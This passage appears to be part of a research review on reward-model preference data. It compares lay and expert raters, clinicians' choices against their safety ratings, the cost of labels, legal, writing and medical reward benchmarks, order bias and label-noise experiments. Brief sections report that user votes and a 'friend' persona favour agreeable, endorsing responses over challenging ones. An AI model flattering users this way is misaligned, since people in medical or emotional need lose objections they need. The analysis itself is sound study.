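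These raters had a definition of endorsement and were looking for it. Someone just picking the better of two answers would presumably notice less, but the trained annotators also found endorsement hard to identify. Their weighted kappa was 0.40 for endorsement, compared with 0.80 for soothing language, and with so few responses the true value for endorsement could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64. The 30 instances are those clear enough for both annotators to identify.

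Lay raters found the three versions about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the averages were 2.73 for no role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Chi and colleagues see a blind spot in preference-based evaluation, since the friend endorsed more and challenged less. But across all of the nearly 9,000 responses, the friend and the therapist differed in endorsement by only about a third of a standard deviation. The lay raters may not have noticed such a difference, or may not have minded it. The trained annotators never rated helpfulness, so it isn't known whether they would have preferred the therapist's answers.

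### Clinicians' choices and their own safety ratings

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preferred, Not Safer* that having clinicians choose between answers isn't enough to address the problems that lay users overlook. Their data come from MOOVE, a platform on which more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries made 26,804 blinded comparisons between answers from 13 language models. The clinicians also rated each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A rating of −1 or lower counts as a failure.

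No lay users took part. The comparison is between a clinician's overall choice and the same clinician's ratings of the same two answers, which isolates the effect of the question asked. Elhassan and colleagues define two rates:

- The safety contradiction rate is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer has a lower rating than the rejected one.
- The safety non-informativeness rate is the share in which the chosen answer's rating is no higher, so it includes both contradictions and equal ratings.

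They calculated these for 5,168 comparisons with complete ratings, about a fifth of the total. The last column below leaves out equal ratings.

| Criterion | Contradiction rate | Non-informativeness rate | Equal ratings | Choice follows the better rating when the ratings differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% | 42.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% | 36.9% | 97% |
| Uncertainty management | 4.0% | 45.3% | 41.3% | 93% |
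| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 96% |

Elhassan and colleagues stress the high non-informativeness rates, but most of these cases are ties, in which a clinician considers two answers equally safe and has to choose on some other ground. When clinicians did see a difference in safety, they nearly always chose the safer answer. This consistency may be inflated, because people tend to rate an answer generously just after choosing it, but these figures don't suggest that clinicians often knowingly prefer the more dangerous answer.

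The paper also tests how well different features predict the choice, using a pseudo-R² that is 0 for a model no better than guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Accuracy and harmlessness together score 0.551. Length and the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness, which the paper calls surface features, score 0.588. Refusals and advice to seek further care score 0.0002.

The difference between 0.551 for the safety ratings and 0.588 for the surface features is small, and it depends on treating completeness as a surface feature. An answer about chest pain that leaves out when to call an ambulance is both incomplete and unsafe. The two groups of features overlap heavily. All the features together reach 0.731, so the surface features add 0.18 to what the safety ratings explain, and the safety ratings add 0.14 to what the surface features explain. Clinicians do seem to reward something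 beyond safety, and preferred answers were longer on average, but these numbers are not strong enough evidence that surface features outweigh safety.

### A correlation that doesn't match its table

The claim in the paper's title rests mainly on a comparison of whole models. Elhassan and colleagues plot each model's preference rank against its rate of harmlessness failures and report a correlation of −0.61 and a rank correlation of −0.64. If the calculation used preference scores rather than ranks, a negative value would mean that more popular models fail less often, which is the opposite of the paper's argument.

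The paper's table gives Bradley–Terry scores and failure rates for twelve models. The correlation between the two is about −0.06, and the rank correlation is almost the same. The table omits a thirteenth model, but even if that model came last on both measures, the rank correlation would only move to about −0.27. None of these values matches the reported figure.

Other statements are also inconsistent with the paper's results. The text refers to highly preferred models with negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy, but no model in the table has a negative average for harmlessness, and the only one with a negative average for accuracy ranks ninth. The reported overall harmlessness failure rate is 22% on short cases and 37% on long ones, although none of the twelve models has a rate above 18%.

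The models were not all tested on the same cases, so a correlation near zero is not good evidence that preference and safety are unrelated. Only some models had to interpret images of electrocardiograms (ECGs), heart tracings that were difficult for every model tested on them. GPT-4o failed on 53% of its ECG cases, while GPT-OSS, the most preferred model, was not given any. A model's failure rate therefore partly reflects how difficult its cases were, whereas its preference score comes from comparisons in which both answers address the same case. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge that the cases differed between models and warn against using the table to rank them.

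The results still illustrate Lambert's point that a chosen response can be wrong. ECG answers failed between 35% and 53% of the time in the table of models and about 90% of the time in a separate table by specialty. At either rate, clinicians must often have been choosing between two bad readings, and a reward model trained on those choices would learn which was less bad. The paper proposes flipping the preference label whenever the clinician rated the rejected answer as safer or more accurate. At the contradiction rates above, this would change at most about 6% of labels, and it wouldn't help with pairs in which both answers fail. Keeping the ratings alongside the preferences would help with those pairs.

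### How well experts can describe their own standards

Anyone who hires experts must also decide which ones to hire. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts, who had about six years' experience on average. Three were language technology researchers and six worked in the IT industry. The experts had scored business proposals that AI systems generated from patents, rating six qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The team then tried to make one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, predict each expert's exact scores.

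Without any information about the expert, the model's accuracy ranged from 2% to 34%. The team also tried adding examples to the prompt, fine-tuning, and model editing, which makes small targeted changes to a model's weights. No method worked best for every expert, and the highest accuracy was 46%.

The experts had described their scoring criteria in a questionnaire. When Lin and colleagues added these descriptions to the background information used in model editing, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 points, and rose for only one. The experts may rely on knowledge they can't put into words. They also filled in the questionnaire after the scoring, so the stated criteria may be rationalisations. Or the 8-billion-parameter model may have handled the longer text badly.

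About three months later, some experts rescored proposals, and only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. The rest moved by one point. The paper doesn't give the number of scores, but the reported shares (37.5%, 25% and 37.5%) match three, two and three out of eight, so the check may have covered as few as eight scores.

Exact scores also depend on how a rater uses the scale. The model's accuracy in matching expert scores for innovativeness averaged 4%. On a five-point scale, always giving the expert's most common score would be right at least 20% of the time, so the model was probably using the scale differently from the experts and not just misjudging which ideas were new. Preference pairs avoid much of this problem. A strict expert and a lenient one can give different scores to both proposals and still prefer the same one, and a one-point shift over three months need not reverse a preference.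 In SciArena, researchers chose between answers and repeated 94% of their votes after at least two weeks.

The study had no lay group, so it can't show that experts are less predictable than other people. Its more useful lesson is that projects that turn experts' stated criteria into a rubric should check that the rubric reproduces the same experts' choices.

### The cost of expert labels

Lyu and colleagues report that physicians worked 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,172.80. This comes to 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per pair, which seems very cheap for three medical opinions.

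The total also appears to include work on rubrics. After the relabelling, GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric for each pair, one physician corrected it and another checked the corrections, repeating the process until they agreed, which took 1.34 rounds on average. With the three labels, the physicians would have had between five and six tasks per pair and less than a minute for each. Either they worked very fast or the total leaves out some of their time. Even if they had spent all of it on labelling, they would have had only 1.8 minutes per label to read a question and two answers and decide.

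Chakrabarty and colleagues paid the MFA writers $75 for ten quality comparisons, or $7.50 each, while the physicians' labels cost at most 72 cents each. The tasks differed, since the writers read up to 900 words and had to justify each choice in two or three sentences. The general readers, who were college graduates, received about $15 an hour, and the physicians earned only 60% more than that. Projects that recruit physicians in high-wage countries will probably need to budget much more.

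The benefit of the spending in the medical case is unclear. Lyu and colleagues trained models on rubrics that GPT-5.1 had derived from the physicians' consensus labels, with and without the physicians' corrections. They don't report results for rubrics derived from the original labels, which would have shown whether the relabelling mattered.

### Whose preference a reward model should learn

The case for users is strongest when their reaction is the purpose of the response. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their general readers as broadly representative of people who buy books, and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a related experiment, recruited lay judges because expert writers aren't always typical consumers. According to *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), one group of readers, most of them lay people, puts more weight on features such as readability and varied vocabulary. If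 a storytelling app's reward model ignores this taste, which novelists may consider unsophisticated, the app will produce stories that suit novelists rather than its users.

Users also know things that experts don't, such as whether they understood the answer. A physician may choose a precise explanation over a simpler one that the patient could have followed.

Users' votes, however, seem to reward responses that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used three language models to grade about 30,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. The graders agreed only modestly on individual responses, with kappas of 0.29 to 0.41, but all three rated the preferred responses more agreeable than the rejected ones in every dataset. Agreeing with the user isn't always a fault, since the user may be right. In medicine or emotional support, though, the people who most need to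 hear an objection are the least likely to vote for a response that raises one.

When experts and lay users disagree, a reasonable way to choose between their labels is to ask whether the users would change their vote if they knew what the expert knows. The person with the blood pressure drug would almost certainly want the warning once they knew the risk, so the physician's label is a better guide to their interests than their own vote. A reader who learns that a paragraph is full of clichés may still enjoy it, and then the expert has no claim to overrule them. Researchers could test this by showing lay raters the expert's reason and letting them vote again. The share who switch would indicate how much of the disagreement comes from missing information and how much from taste.

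Sometimes the experts are also the users, as on *MedArena* (2026), where clinicians ask their own questions and compare two models' answers. Many of the questions are about treatment, documentation and how to talk to patients. The clinicians' votes are the right target for a tool that clinicians will use, but they would be a poor guide to how the same tool should explain a diagnosis to a patient. For that, a project needs clinicians to judge whether the explanation is correct and patients to judge whether it is clear.

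## General reward models tested on domain benchmarks

Once a project has decided whose preferences to follow, it needs a reward model that can predict them. The easiest option is to use one already trained on general preference pairs. Benchmarks in law, creative writing and medicine test how well such models, or ordinary language models prompted to act as judges, rank specialised responses. The legal and writing benchmark papers both conclude that general preference training doesn't carry over well, although the legal benchmark's own figures suggest otherwise.

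### How LegalRewardBench made its labels

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, built 1,331 preference pairs from 41 kinds of Chinese legal task, which they sorted into five levels.

| Level | Example of a task | Pairs | Average length, preferred | Average length, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Reciting a statute | 306 | 450 | 436 |
| Understanding | Extracting a timeline from a case | 228 | 671 | 567 |
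| Analysis | Identifying the disputed issues | 377 | 662 | 446 |
| Decision | Predicting a prison sentence | 296 | 648 | 346 |
| Writing | Drafting an indictment | 124 | 995 | 875 |

Most of the queries came from in-house data and the rest from legal exams and an older benchmark called LawBench. Every query has a reference answer. About 30 models, with between 3 billion and a trillion parameters, wrote the responses, and except in the writing tasks they had to show their reasoning before the final answer. The labels then took four steps:

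1. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote a rubric for each task, working from the reference answer.
2. A program or a language model scored every response from 0 to 100. For sentence prediction, a program deducted one point for each month by which the response missed the true sentence. Another rule covered the recitation of statutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored everything else against the rubric, which accounts for 86% of the final pairs.
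3. The team paired a response from the top half with one whose score was at least 10% lower.
4. One of five master's students in law compared the two responses, again using the rubric. The team kept the pair only if the student preferred the response with the higher score.

One exam question concerns a company that hasn't paid a 70,000-yuan fine. According to the rubric, the authority should send a written demand, add 3% of the fine for each day of delay up to the amount of the fine, and apply to a court within three months if the company still doesn't pay. The preferred response gives the 3% rate and the cap. The rejected response is vague about the rate, although it describes the written demand more fully. Neither mentions the three-month deadline. A "preferred" label means a response meets the rubric better, and a client might still find the other one easier to follow.

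### What the filter keeps

The students agreed with the automatic scores on 79.9% of pairs. The finished benchmark contains only pairs where the two agreed, so this figure must describe the pairs before filtering. The filter therefore removed about one pair in five, or roughly 330.

Combining two judges in this way can produce very clean labels. If the scorer and the student made independent mistakes, 80% agreement would mean that each was wrong on about 11% of pairs. Both would be wrong on only about 1.6% of the pairs that were kept, so the accuracy ceiling would be around 98%.

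The students' and Gemini's mistakes are not independent, because an error in the rubric they shared would mislead both. They agreed most often (90%) on the writing tasks, where the students also saw Gemini's reasons for its scores because the case files were too long to compare easily.

Like the filter in HelpSteer3-Preference, this filter tends to remove real differences of opinion along with mistakes. A language model with a rubric can settle the remaining pairs, so they are probably easier for other language models too.

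For a separate check, the team had people label 5% of the pairs independently of each other. They agreed on 79.2% overall, with a range from 64.7% on Analysis to 96.2% on Writing. These figures rest on very few pairs. The one for Analysis is what 11 matches out of 17 would give, and with $\hat p = 11/17$, $n = 17$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} = 0.62 \pm 0.21$$

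or 41% to 83%. Agreement on legal analysis could be worse than a coin toss or better than the overall average.

### Do general preferences transfer to law?

Claude Opus 4.7, which Huang and colleagues prompted to choose the better response, had the highest accuracy at 86.85%. GPT-5.5 reached 83.66%. The best reward models with preference training were Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM, a generative model, at 78.25% and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a discriminative one, at 78.14%. Huang and colleagues infer from this gap that general preferences hardly transfer to the legal domain.

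But the top prompted models are mostly far larger than the trained ones, and size matters a lot on this benchmark. Within the Qwen3 family, prompted models' scores rise from 74.87% with 4 billion parameters to 81.52% with 235 billion. A better test of transfer is to compare each trained reward model with the language model it started from, which can usually be identified from the reward model's name.

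| Starting model | Prompted, no preference training | After general preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.69 | 78.14 (Skywork V2), 78.25 (Nemotron) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.36 | 70.85 (Skywork V2), 68.90 (RM-RB2), 67.02 (Skywork v0.2) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 56.20 | 71.37 (Skywork V2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.78 | 68.22 (RM-R1) |

General preference training seems to help somewhat with law, since six of the seven trained models beat their starting model. No single gain of two or three points is strong evidence, because sampling error on 1,331 pairs is a little over two points either way. The Skywork model is also ahead of Qwen3-8B at all five levels, and slightly ahead of the prompted Qwen3-14B, which is nearly twice its size. Part of the gain may have little to do with legal quality, since a small model such as Llama-3.2-3B can fail just because it follows the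 comparison instructions poorly.

Legal training did not have a clear effect either. LegalOne-8B, a language model specialised in law, scored 74.68%. It did well on Knowledge (83.50%, against 76.47% for Qwen3-8B) but was close to chance on Writing (54.84%), so knowing the statutes apparently doesn't make a model good at comparing two indictments.

The difference in response length complicates all of these results. Preferred responses average 642.6 in length, against 482.0 for rejected ones, so a reward model that favours long answers would have an advantage. Claude leads the Skywork model by 14.7 points on Knowledge, where the two responses are about equally long, but by only 2.9 points on Analysis and 7.8 on Decision, where the preferred response is 48% and 88% longer. This pattern would appear if the Skywork model rewarded length. However, Knowledge also tests memory of the law, which favours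 a large model, and five levels are too few to separate the two explanations. It would be useful to know the accuracy of always picking the longer response.

Many of the models used as judges had also written some of the responses. To check whether they were biased toward their own responses, Huang and colleagues compared how often each model chose its own response with how often the labels favoured it. Every model they list chose its own response less often than the labels did, and they conclude that this bias is not a major problem. However, the check can miss such bias. If the labels favour a strong model's responses in 80% of pairs, and that model is an unbiased judge that is right on 80% of pairs, it would choose its own response in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. A bias of five points toward its own responses would raise this to 73%, which is still below the labels' 80%.

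### Adding the reference answer

When Huang and colleagues added the reference answer to the prompt, accuracy rose from 86.85% to 91.81% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 80.54% to 88.73% for GPT-5.2, and from 77.84% to 86.14% for Qwen3-14B. The small Qwen model with a reference was about as accurate as Claude without one.

Some gain from seeing the reference answer was almost guaranteed, because the annotators had written the rubrics from the reference answers and the labels follow the rubrics. A judge that sees the reference therefore has part of the marking scheme. On Writing, however, GPT-4o lost three points with the reference and Kimi-K2.5 lost five, perhaps because an indictment can be good without resembling the reference, although 124 pairs are too few to be sure.

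A developer can use this method for exam questions and decided cases, but not for a client's new question, which has no reference answer. Asking the judge to write its own rubric first is not a good substitute. It changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points for four of the five models tested, and lowered Kimi-K2.5's accuracy from 80.65% to 71.83%.

### Training on legal pairs

Huang and colleagues also tried to train a legal reward model. They took queries from judicial exams and from LegalDelta, an existing collection of legal tasks, and sampled six responses to each from two language models. GPT-5.2 scored the responses against the reference answer, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. This produced about 39,000 pairs, 33,000 of them from exams, and no human checked the preferences.

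The team trained discriminative models with the Bradley–Terry loss. They trained generative ones by reinforcement learning, with a reward for naming the right response.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.69 | 65.78 |
| None, with the reference answer in the prompt | 82.26 | 71.11 |
| Discriminative, 6,000 LegalDelta pairs | 68.44 | 73.03 |
| Discriminative, all 39,000 pairs | 72.95 | 72.58 |
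| Generative, 6,000 LegalDelta pairs | 76.15 | 63.82 |
| Generative, all 39,000 pairs | 78.96 | 70.81 |

Huang and colleagues fairly describe the gains as limited and inconsistent. The same discriminative training improved Qwen2.5 by about seven points but made Qwen3 worse. Generative training on the full dataset improved both models, by 3.3 and 5.0 points. Putting the reference answer in the prompt helped Qwen3-8B more than any training run did.

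These runs also test transfer a second time, because the Skywork and Nemotron models, like the legal models, started from Qwen3-8B. Discriminative models scored 78.14% with general preference training and 72.95% with legal training. Generative models scored 78.25% and 78.96%, respectively, which is no real difference. Legal pairs had no clear advantage in either case, which suggests that general preferences do transfer to law. The LexReward results for Chinese law suggest the same.

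Good legal pairs could still be useful. The general models had different training recipes and amounts of data. The legal pairs came mostly from exams, and pairing the best and worst of six responses may make the choice too easy for a model to learn much about close cases. Huang and colleagues argue that the queries can't be the main problem, since earlier work had used the LegalDelta data to improve a language model, but good queries can still produce uninformative pairs.

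They also tested whether judges that score higher on the benchmark pick better legal answers. Qwen3-4B wrote four responses to each of 100 questions from LawBench and another legal benchmark, LexEval, and ten judges each picked the best response. Ranking the judges by the quality of their picks gave almost the same order as LegalRewardBench, with a rank correlation of 0.976. The differences in quality were small. Taking a single response scored 51.02, the Skywork model's picks scored 52.38, and the picks of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 54.29. LawBench also supplied 182 of the pairs in LegalRewardBench, so the two tests share some types of task.

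### Creative writing without errors

LegalRewardBench mostly tests for correctness. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a reward model's accuracy remains when neither response contains a mistake. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese response pairs in eight genres, including fiction, poetry, scripts, advertising and functional documents such as product manuals.

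Two creative writing instructors outlined the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts, and 20 models wrote five responses to each. An automated screen then removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt.

Eleven annotators judged the rest, four in English and seven in Chinese. Each had passed a test that involved critiquing sample texts. They then had eight hours of training, in which they scored 50 practice examples, discussed their disagreements and completed a calibration round where the team measured their agreement. They didn't compare responses directly. Each annotator gave every response a score from 0 to 3, where 1 means formulaic, 2 competent but predictable, and 3 creative enough to publish. The team accepted a pair if it met three conditions:

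- At least two of three annotators put the responses in the same order.
- The scores differed by at least one point.
- A check found no confounding factor, such as a large difference in length.

Despite the last condition, the preferred responses are longer. In English, their median length is 962 words, compared with 792 for the rejected responses, and the means are 1,450 and 840. In Chinese, the medians are 1,341 and 1,219.

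Some differences in correctness also remain. The guidelines for a score of 1 include awkward word choice and answering in the wrong language. Annotators also had to consider whether a response met the prompt's constraints and, in non-fiction, whether its facts were accurate. The median Chinese pair has one response with a score of 3 and one with a score of 1. Many pairs therefore contrast a publishable text with a flawed one, so the choice between them depends on more than taste.

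### Is the generative model really 29 points better?

Ying and colleagues report that discriminative reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while generative reward models reached 81.8%. They take the gap as a sign that judging creative quality requires written reasoning.

The 52.7% and 81.8% figures are not directly comparable. The first is an average over four discriminative models and two languages. The second is the English score of one generative model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, and is the highest of the six generative results. The three generative models average 64.6% over both languages, about 12 points above the discriminative average. The best discriminative model in English, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6%, about the same as the 14-billion-parameter generative model at 62.5%.

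The discriminative results may also contain a copying error. AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same English accuracy in seven of the eight genres and on average, which two unrelated models wouldn't produce by chance.

Scores range from 18.2% for AceMath-7B on Chinese poetry to 92% for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B on English poetry. Ying and colleagues see this spread as evidence that reward models learn unreliable rules for each genre. However, the 18.2% is imprecise, since it would correspond to two correct pairs out of 11, with a 95% interval from 5% to 48%. A model that guessed on 11 pairs would typically score about 15 points above or below 50%. Genres with more pairs give a better idea of how stable a model is. In English fiction, RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.9% and Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.0%, so the models still differ there, but by much less.

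Later work has not reproduced the best result. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B at 59.8% on the benchmark, 22 points lower. It lists a related model, RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, at 57.4%, close to its original English score of 56.8%, so the two teams' methods don't seem to differ in a way that affects every model. The highest score in the newer comparison is 63.2%, for Rubric-ARM, which writes a rubric for the prompt before judging the responses.

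The order of the responses might explain part of the discrepancy. In the same paper, reversing the order changed RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's score on an instruction-following benchmark by 12 points. If the original test usually placed the preferred response in the position the model tends to choose, the model's measured accuracy would have been too high. Until the discrepancy is explained, the 81.8% figure is a poor basis for choosing generative reward models.

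Generative reward models also show no general advantage on other writing tests. In *RMGAP*, the benchmark of stated style preferences, Zhou and Li found that the best discriminative model did slightly better on writing (67.7%) than on reasoning, while a generative model scored 65.7% on reasoning and 62.4% on writing. They suspect that the length of the writing responses makes generative models less accurate. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a discriminative model trained on writing preferences scored 64.7% on a test of cultural and creative writing, compared with 56.4% for a general Skywork model. A generative model trained on less writing data was only about a point better than Skywork. Training on writing preferences seems to have mattered more there than the type of model.

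### When the verdict depends on the order

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer language models on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. A model that picks the response in the same position both times is right once and wrong once, so it scores 50% on that pair. The last column estimates accuracy without those pairs, counting only the ones where the model chose the same response in both orders.

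| Prompted model | Accuracy (%) | Pairs where the choice changed with the order (%) | Accuracy on the other pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9 | 21.3 | 68 |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1 | 17.9 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4 | 62.0 | 72 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9 | 10.6 | 57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7 | 46.0 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1 | 78.7 | 55 |

Newer models haven't solved the benchmark, but they fail in different ways. Kimi-K2.6's choices were nearly always consistent but often wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its choice on most pairs but was fairly accurate on the rest, so its average understates its ability to judge the writing. However, the pairs on which it was consistent may just have been the easy ones.

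A discriminative reward model scores each response separately, so the order of the responses can't affect its scores. An average near 50% therefore suggests that its scores have little to do with what the annotators valued, whereas a prompted model can get the same average by mostly choosing whichever response comes first.

### Medical images

*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models that can interpret images on 1,026 cases, each with a medical image, a question and two responses. The team kept questions that fewer than three of five small models could answer, then drew two responses for each at random from a pool written by 12 larger models.

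Three general practitioners with four to five years of experience chose the better response on six criteria: accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality. A majority vote settled uncertain cases. To check consistency, Ding and colleagues examined 84 of these cases and found that at least two physicians always agreed, which is guaranteed when three people choose between two options. The share of unanimous votes is informative, and Ding and colleagues report full agreement for most criteria.

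Even the strongest commercial models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1, agreed only moderately with the physicians, and specialised medical models such as HuatuoGPT-Vision did little better than chance. General models with 7 billion parameters scored about 51% to 65% when results were broken down by organ. Fine-tuning on separate training data improved accuracy substantially. All 32 models were language models acting as judges, so the benchmark provides little evidence about discriminative reward models trained on general preferences.

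### Three standards for a correct preference

| | LegalRewardBench | WritingPreferenceBench | Med-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preferred response | Meets more of a rubric based on a reference answer | Has a higher score for creative quality | Is the physicians' choice on a given criterion |
| Who decides | Automatic scorer and one law student | Three trained annotators | Three general practitioners |
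| Minimum difference | 10% in score, and a place in the top half | One point on a scale from 0 to 3 | None |
| Disputed pairs | Removed | Kept if two of three agree on the order | Kept, with a majority vote |

The differences in the last two rows of the table would give law higher top scores than medicine or fiction even if the domains were equally hard to judge, so the scores don't show that law is easier. For example, a judge that is right on 90% of pairs with a clear difference in quality and 60% of close ones would score 75% on a benchmark with equal numbers of both. If the benchmark excluded the close pairs by requiring a minimum difference, the same judge would score 90%. LegalRewardBench has such a requirement. Med-RewardBench doesn't, and it also selected questions that small models couldn't answer.

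Disputed pairs have a similar effect. LegalRewardBench removes them, while the other two benchmarks can label a pair by a two-to-one vote, which lowers the highest accuracy a model can reach on them. The three teams also tested different models in different years and handled the order of responses differently.

Comparing one model's scores across benchmarks avoids some of these problems, but not all. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scores 68.2% on the legal pairs. Two teams report different scores for it on the English writing pairs, 81.8% and 59.8%, so whether law or writing is harder for this model depends on which team's result one uses.

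## Training experiments that compare preference datasets

It is hard to judge a preference dataset from the benchmark score of a reward model trained on it, because reward models also differ in size, starting point and training recipe. Training experiments therefore start from the same language model each time and change the preference dataset. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the data, although two datasets can differ in prompts, responses, annotators and labelling rules at once.

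### When more pairs stop helping

In 2024, Shen and colleagues compared preference datasets by training reward models on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMSYS (Chatbot Arena votes with ties removed) and SafeRLHF (about 30,000 pairs on safety). They knew of no earlier systematic comparison. They built the reward models from OPT-350m, TinyLlama-1B and two 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, one already tuned for chat. They dropped examples longer than 512 tokens, roughly 400 words, so the results may not hold for long legal or medical answers.

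They first repeatedly doubled the training data and measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset. Accuracy rose most on SafeRLHF, by 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling, depending on the model. Models needed at least half of SafeRLHF's pairs to reach 95% of their final accuracy, but only 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF's.

A dataset can stop helping early because its pairs are repetitive, or because its labels are so noisy that the model soon nears the accuracy ceiling. Either could be true of HH-RLHF, and the curves don't distinguish between them.

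On RewardBench, extra data often made no difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. The choice of dataset mattered more. At every sample size, UltraFeedback was best for Chat, HH-RLHF for Reasoning and SafeRLHF for Safety.

Shen and colleagues also report that training on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, but they don't name the task. It can't be Reasoning, where HH-RLHF always led, and is probably Safety. If so, the result shows only that a small safety dataset beat a much larger mixed one on a safety test.

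HH-RLHF is also relevant to safety, since tens of thousands of its pairs are about harmlessness. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly for helpfulness did worse than chance on harmlessness, so the helpfulness pairs in HH-RLHF may have partly offset the effect of its harmlessness pairs.

### Flipping the labels

To test how well models tolerate label noise, Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs. They conclude that performance hardly changes until 30% to 40% of pairs are swapped. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy each model kept with 30% of pairs swapped.

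| Training dataset | OPT-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |

These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. Suppose a model's peak accuracy on HH-RLHF is 73%, about what Cheng and colleagues reached with a model of similar size. Guessing would achieve 68% of that peak. A model that keeps 78.9% of its peak has an accuracy of about 58%, so it has lost two thirds of its advantage over guessing. A model that keeps 95% has an accuracy of about 69% and has lost much less of that advantage.

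The Bradley–Terry model helps explain why random flips do so little damage in the other cases. If annotators prefer response A with probability $q$ and the experimenter flips a share $p$ of the labels, the training data contain a preference for A with probability

$$q' = q(1-p) + (1-q)p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q' - \tfrac12 = (1-2p)\left(q - \tfrac12\right)$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.3$, $q'$ is 0.66. A model that learns this new probability still correctly ranks A as the better response, but the score difference that fits the data drops from 2.20 to 0.66. In practice, Shen and colleagues observed that as they flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 while most of the rankings stayed the same.

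Flipping 30% of the labels shrinks the signal in each label to 40% of its original size, so a developer needs roughly $1/0.4^2$, or six, times as many pairs to estimate a preference equally well. A dataset with many redundant pairs can tolerate this loss. HH-RLHF did worst with three of the four models, although by this reasoning it should have tolerated the flips best. The models may have memorised some of the wrong labels, or HH-RLHF may have had a weaker signal to begin with.

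Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF was noisy to begin with, because its predicted probabilities collapsed towards 0.5 faster than those of most other datasets. The responses within each of its pairs are also very similar, which could contribute to the faster collapse.

Flipping labels improved one measure, calibration error, which is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. With 30% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, it fell from 0.183 to 0.086. This doesn't justify adding noise because, as the paper points out, a model that always predicts 0.5 has no calibration error but is useless.

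Randomly flipped labels simulate careless annotators but not annotators who share a bias, and collecting more labels would only reinforce a shared bias. The experiment therefore doesn't show that lay labels can safely replace expert ones.

The team also tested whether it helps to train on pairs with clearly different responses. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, kept pairs whose similarity was below 0.8, and compared training on these pairs with training on a random sample of the same size. Only the smallest model benefited from the filtering. The similarity scores came from a very small language model, so they may not reflect differences that a 7-billion-parameter model can use.

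### A transfer matrix for helpfulness and harmlessness

Researchers can compare preference datasets on a shared external test such as RewardBench, or they can train on each dataset and test on all the others. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using three helpfulness and three harmlessness datasets. They mainly studied reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels, but they also trained models on the original labels for comparison, so their full results include a transfer matrix for ordinary preference data.

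The table gives pairwise accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on the original helpfulness labels. Rows are training datasets, and columns are test datasets.

| Trained on | Pairs in training split | Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 115,396 | 72.6 | 67.8 | 71.5 |
| HelpSteer3 | 17,708 | 61.0 | 79.3 | 73.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 53,748 | 64.7 | 71.3 | 77.3 |

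Anthropic Helpful is the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The harmlessness datasets are the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF (the safety data that Shen and colleagues also used), and RAIL, which scores responses on several criteria for responsible AI.

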